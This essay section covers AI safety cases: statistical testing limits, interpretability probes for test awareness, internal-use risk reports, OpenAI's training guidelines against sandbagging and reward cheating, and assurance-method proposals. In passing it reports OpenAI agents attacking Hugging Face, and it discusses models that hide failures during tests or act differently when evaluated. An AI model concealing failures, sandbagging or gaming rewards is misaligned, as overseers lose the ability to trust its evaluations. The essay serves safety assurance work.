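After 3,000 trials without a failure, there is a 50% chance that the next 3,000 will also have no failures, and a 0.03% chance that a day with 10 million uses will have none.

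Now suppose that researchers have studied the network's mechanism and think there is a 50% chance that it makes the failure impossible. If it doesn't, they know nothing about the failure rate, as before. After 3,000 clean trials, the probability that the failure is impossible is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/3,001) ≈ 99.97%.

A clean day is now at least that likely. Testing and internal evidence together support a claim that neither could support alone, even though the internal evidence was no better than a coin toss.

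The calculation assumes that a model that can fail is likely to fail often, so 3,000 trials would nearly always expose it. If such a model instead fails only once in a million uses, it would pass all 3,000 trials 99.7% of the time, and a clean record would raise the probability that the failure is impossible only from 50% to 50.1%. At ten million uses a day, the model could still fail ten times a day. For rare failures, and for any that a model conceals during tests, almost all the support for the claim has to come from the internal evidence.

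Researchers would then need to show that no mechanism other than the one they studied can produce the failure, which is a claim of absence like those in the previous section. They would also need to define the failure, since they can't look for every cause of an outcome that nobody has specified.

Internal evidence might help fill a gap in DeepMind's safety case. The reviewers point out that the awareness tests measure only behavior, so they can't distinguish a model that lacks situational awareness from one that has it and doesn't act on it. They also note that DeepMind did not use interpretability to examine the model's internal states. A probe might show whether the model's activations distinguish a test from real use. If they did, the developer would have good reason to distrust a poor score on the awareness tests. If the probe found nothing, the developer could conclude that the model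 doesn't make this distinction only by assuming that the probe would have detected it.

Even a reliable probe for situational awareness would need a threshold. Most language models are trained on a lot of text about language models, so they have some of the knowledge that DeepMind counts as situational awareness. DeepMind did not define how much of this knowledge counts as "basic".

Developers now have legal reasons to write such arguments down. Laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI call for reports on internal use, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format for them. Internal use matters because companies often run their most capable models themselves first. Anthropic, for example, used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before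 announcing the model.

Their format organises evidence under means, motive and opportunity, as a detective might. For harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative, capability tests are evidence of means, and the model's permissions and the monitoring around it are evidence of opportunity. They list interpretability results, records of misbehaviour and tests that tempt the model to misbehave as evidence of motive. Many of their recommendations follow assessments that Anthropic and other developers already publish in risk reports.

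Harm requires all three factors, so a developer can argue that any one of them is missing. Internal evidence supports the claim that the model has no motive to sabotage its developer's work. The strength of that claim depends on what counts as a motive in a network and on how often the search would find a motive that was present. The format excludes unintentional mistakes, such as faulty code a model writes because the task is too hard for it. Delaney and colleagues consider these important but outside their scope. A report could therefore be correct that a model has no motive for sabotage, and the model could still cause something like the CrowdStrike outage.

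### Safety cases for training

Most of these arguments concern the release or use of a finished model. In September 2026 OpenAI extended the idea to training, while it was working on stronger safeguards after its AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that the complexity of each new level of capability makes it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

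The post offers initial guidelines, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes them in more detail. They cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating on tasks, strengthen the sealed environments where models train, keep records that a model can't alter, and monitor runs, with automatic pauses after serious alerts. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and block a run if this recognition passes set thresholds.

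That last guideline addresses sandbagging directly. Another concerns the reasoning that models write before acting. OpenAI recommends hiding this reasoning from the automated graders that decide a model's rewards. Otherwise, training could teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, and people who read it to look for misbehaviour would learn less from it. Hiding the reasoning is a practical defence against Goodhart's law because it keeps the evidence for the safety case from becoming a training target.

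An auditor could check whether a developer had followed most of these guidelines. A safety case would also need an argument that a run that follows them has an acceptably low risk of a specified harm.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced a safety-case process and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Models must pass a safety review before each new stage, from sealed research environments to use by employees and then by the public. OpenAI adds that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on restricting what models can access.

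By the start of December, OpenAI had also proposed that developers use a common set of safety checks, to be passed before anyone trains models beyond agreed limits. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, according to ai-today.org's AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). According to the summary, the proposal specifies neither the threshold nor how a developer would pass. Until someone defines both, two developers could apply the check to the same model and get different results without either making a mistake.

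### Proposals to rebuild the argument

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out most of the method. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case at the start of a project and maintain it until they retire the system. They identify hazards first and change the design to reduce them. AI safety cases, including those in Clymer and colleagues' framework, mostly try to justify a system after its developers have built it.

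Feakins and colleagues compare AI with aircraft engines. An engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one part of the argument. For AI, the equivalent might be to change the training data so that a model never learns much about chemical weapons, and to record why. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case similarly wanted evidence about the developer's processes and organisation as well as about the model. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

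This would make many safety cases stronger, but the comparison with engines has a limit. An engineer who thickens a turbine blade can calculate how much stronger it becomes. Lee and colleagues argue that the traditional method breaks down here for AI, because developers discover many of a model's abilities after training rather than designing them line by line. The supplier may also update a model without telling the company that built a product on it, so the safety case may describe a system that no longer exists.

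Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates for safety cases. The types of evidence they list include "mechanistic" evidence, test results, expert judgement and formal proofs. One template covers tasks that have no reliable set of right answers. Their example is an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. Since nobody can say for certain which bid was best, the developer argues that the system is no worse than the existing process.

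Comparing a system with current practice avoids the question of how safe is safe enough by using current practice as the standard. If an appeals panel overturns 4% of human evaluators' decisions and 3% of the system's, that is some evidence that the system is no worse, even if nobody has defined a good decision. The conclusion still depends on whether the panel catches human errors and the system's errors equally well. Such a claim is much harder to make when there is no existing practice to compare with, as for a model that does research no person could do.

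In August 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to make decision-makers' understanding open to inspection. Robin Bloomfield and Stephen Barrett, who both worked on the DeepMind review, worry that a polished safety case no longer proves that anyone understands the risk. Developers work under great time pressure, and an AI system can now write much of a safety case for them.

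The method requires two documents. The first, the Understanding Basis, explains why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. Its writers show that the argument is consistent and rests on facts. They also show that it agrees with outside sources, or explain why it doesn't. Finally, they list its "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that are not strictly true but are true enough for the purpose. One example could be "A model that fails these eleven tests lacks situational awareness". This might be true enough for deciding whether to run more experiments, but not for deciding whether to give the model access to Google's update systems.

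The second document, the Personal Understanding Statement, is a small safety case about the decision-maker. Its top claim is that she understands enough to make the decision. She has to show that she understands the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and why she has framed the decision as she has. For each, an assessor looks for evidence that she can explain it, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it, and revise it. She also records what she doesn't understand and whether it matters.

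Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional company that makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write their code. They started from DeepMind's case and played the roles themselves. They also applied the method to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, where the uncertainty and stakes are much higher. They report that the method could be applied to both, and that using it led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument as they went.

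That is encouraging, but the people who designed the method also judged the trial, and they have not yet given the tests of understanding to a real decision-maker. For example, an assessor might ask a manager at the robot company which incident would show that DeepMind's top claim was false. To answer, she would have to choose her own threshold for severe harm.
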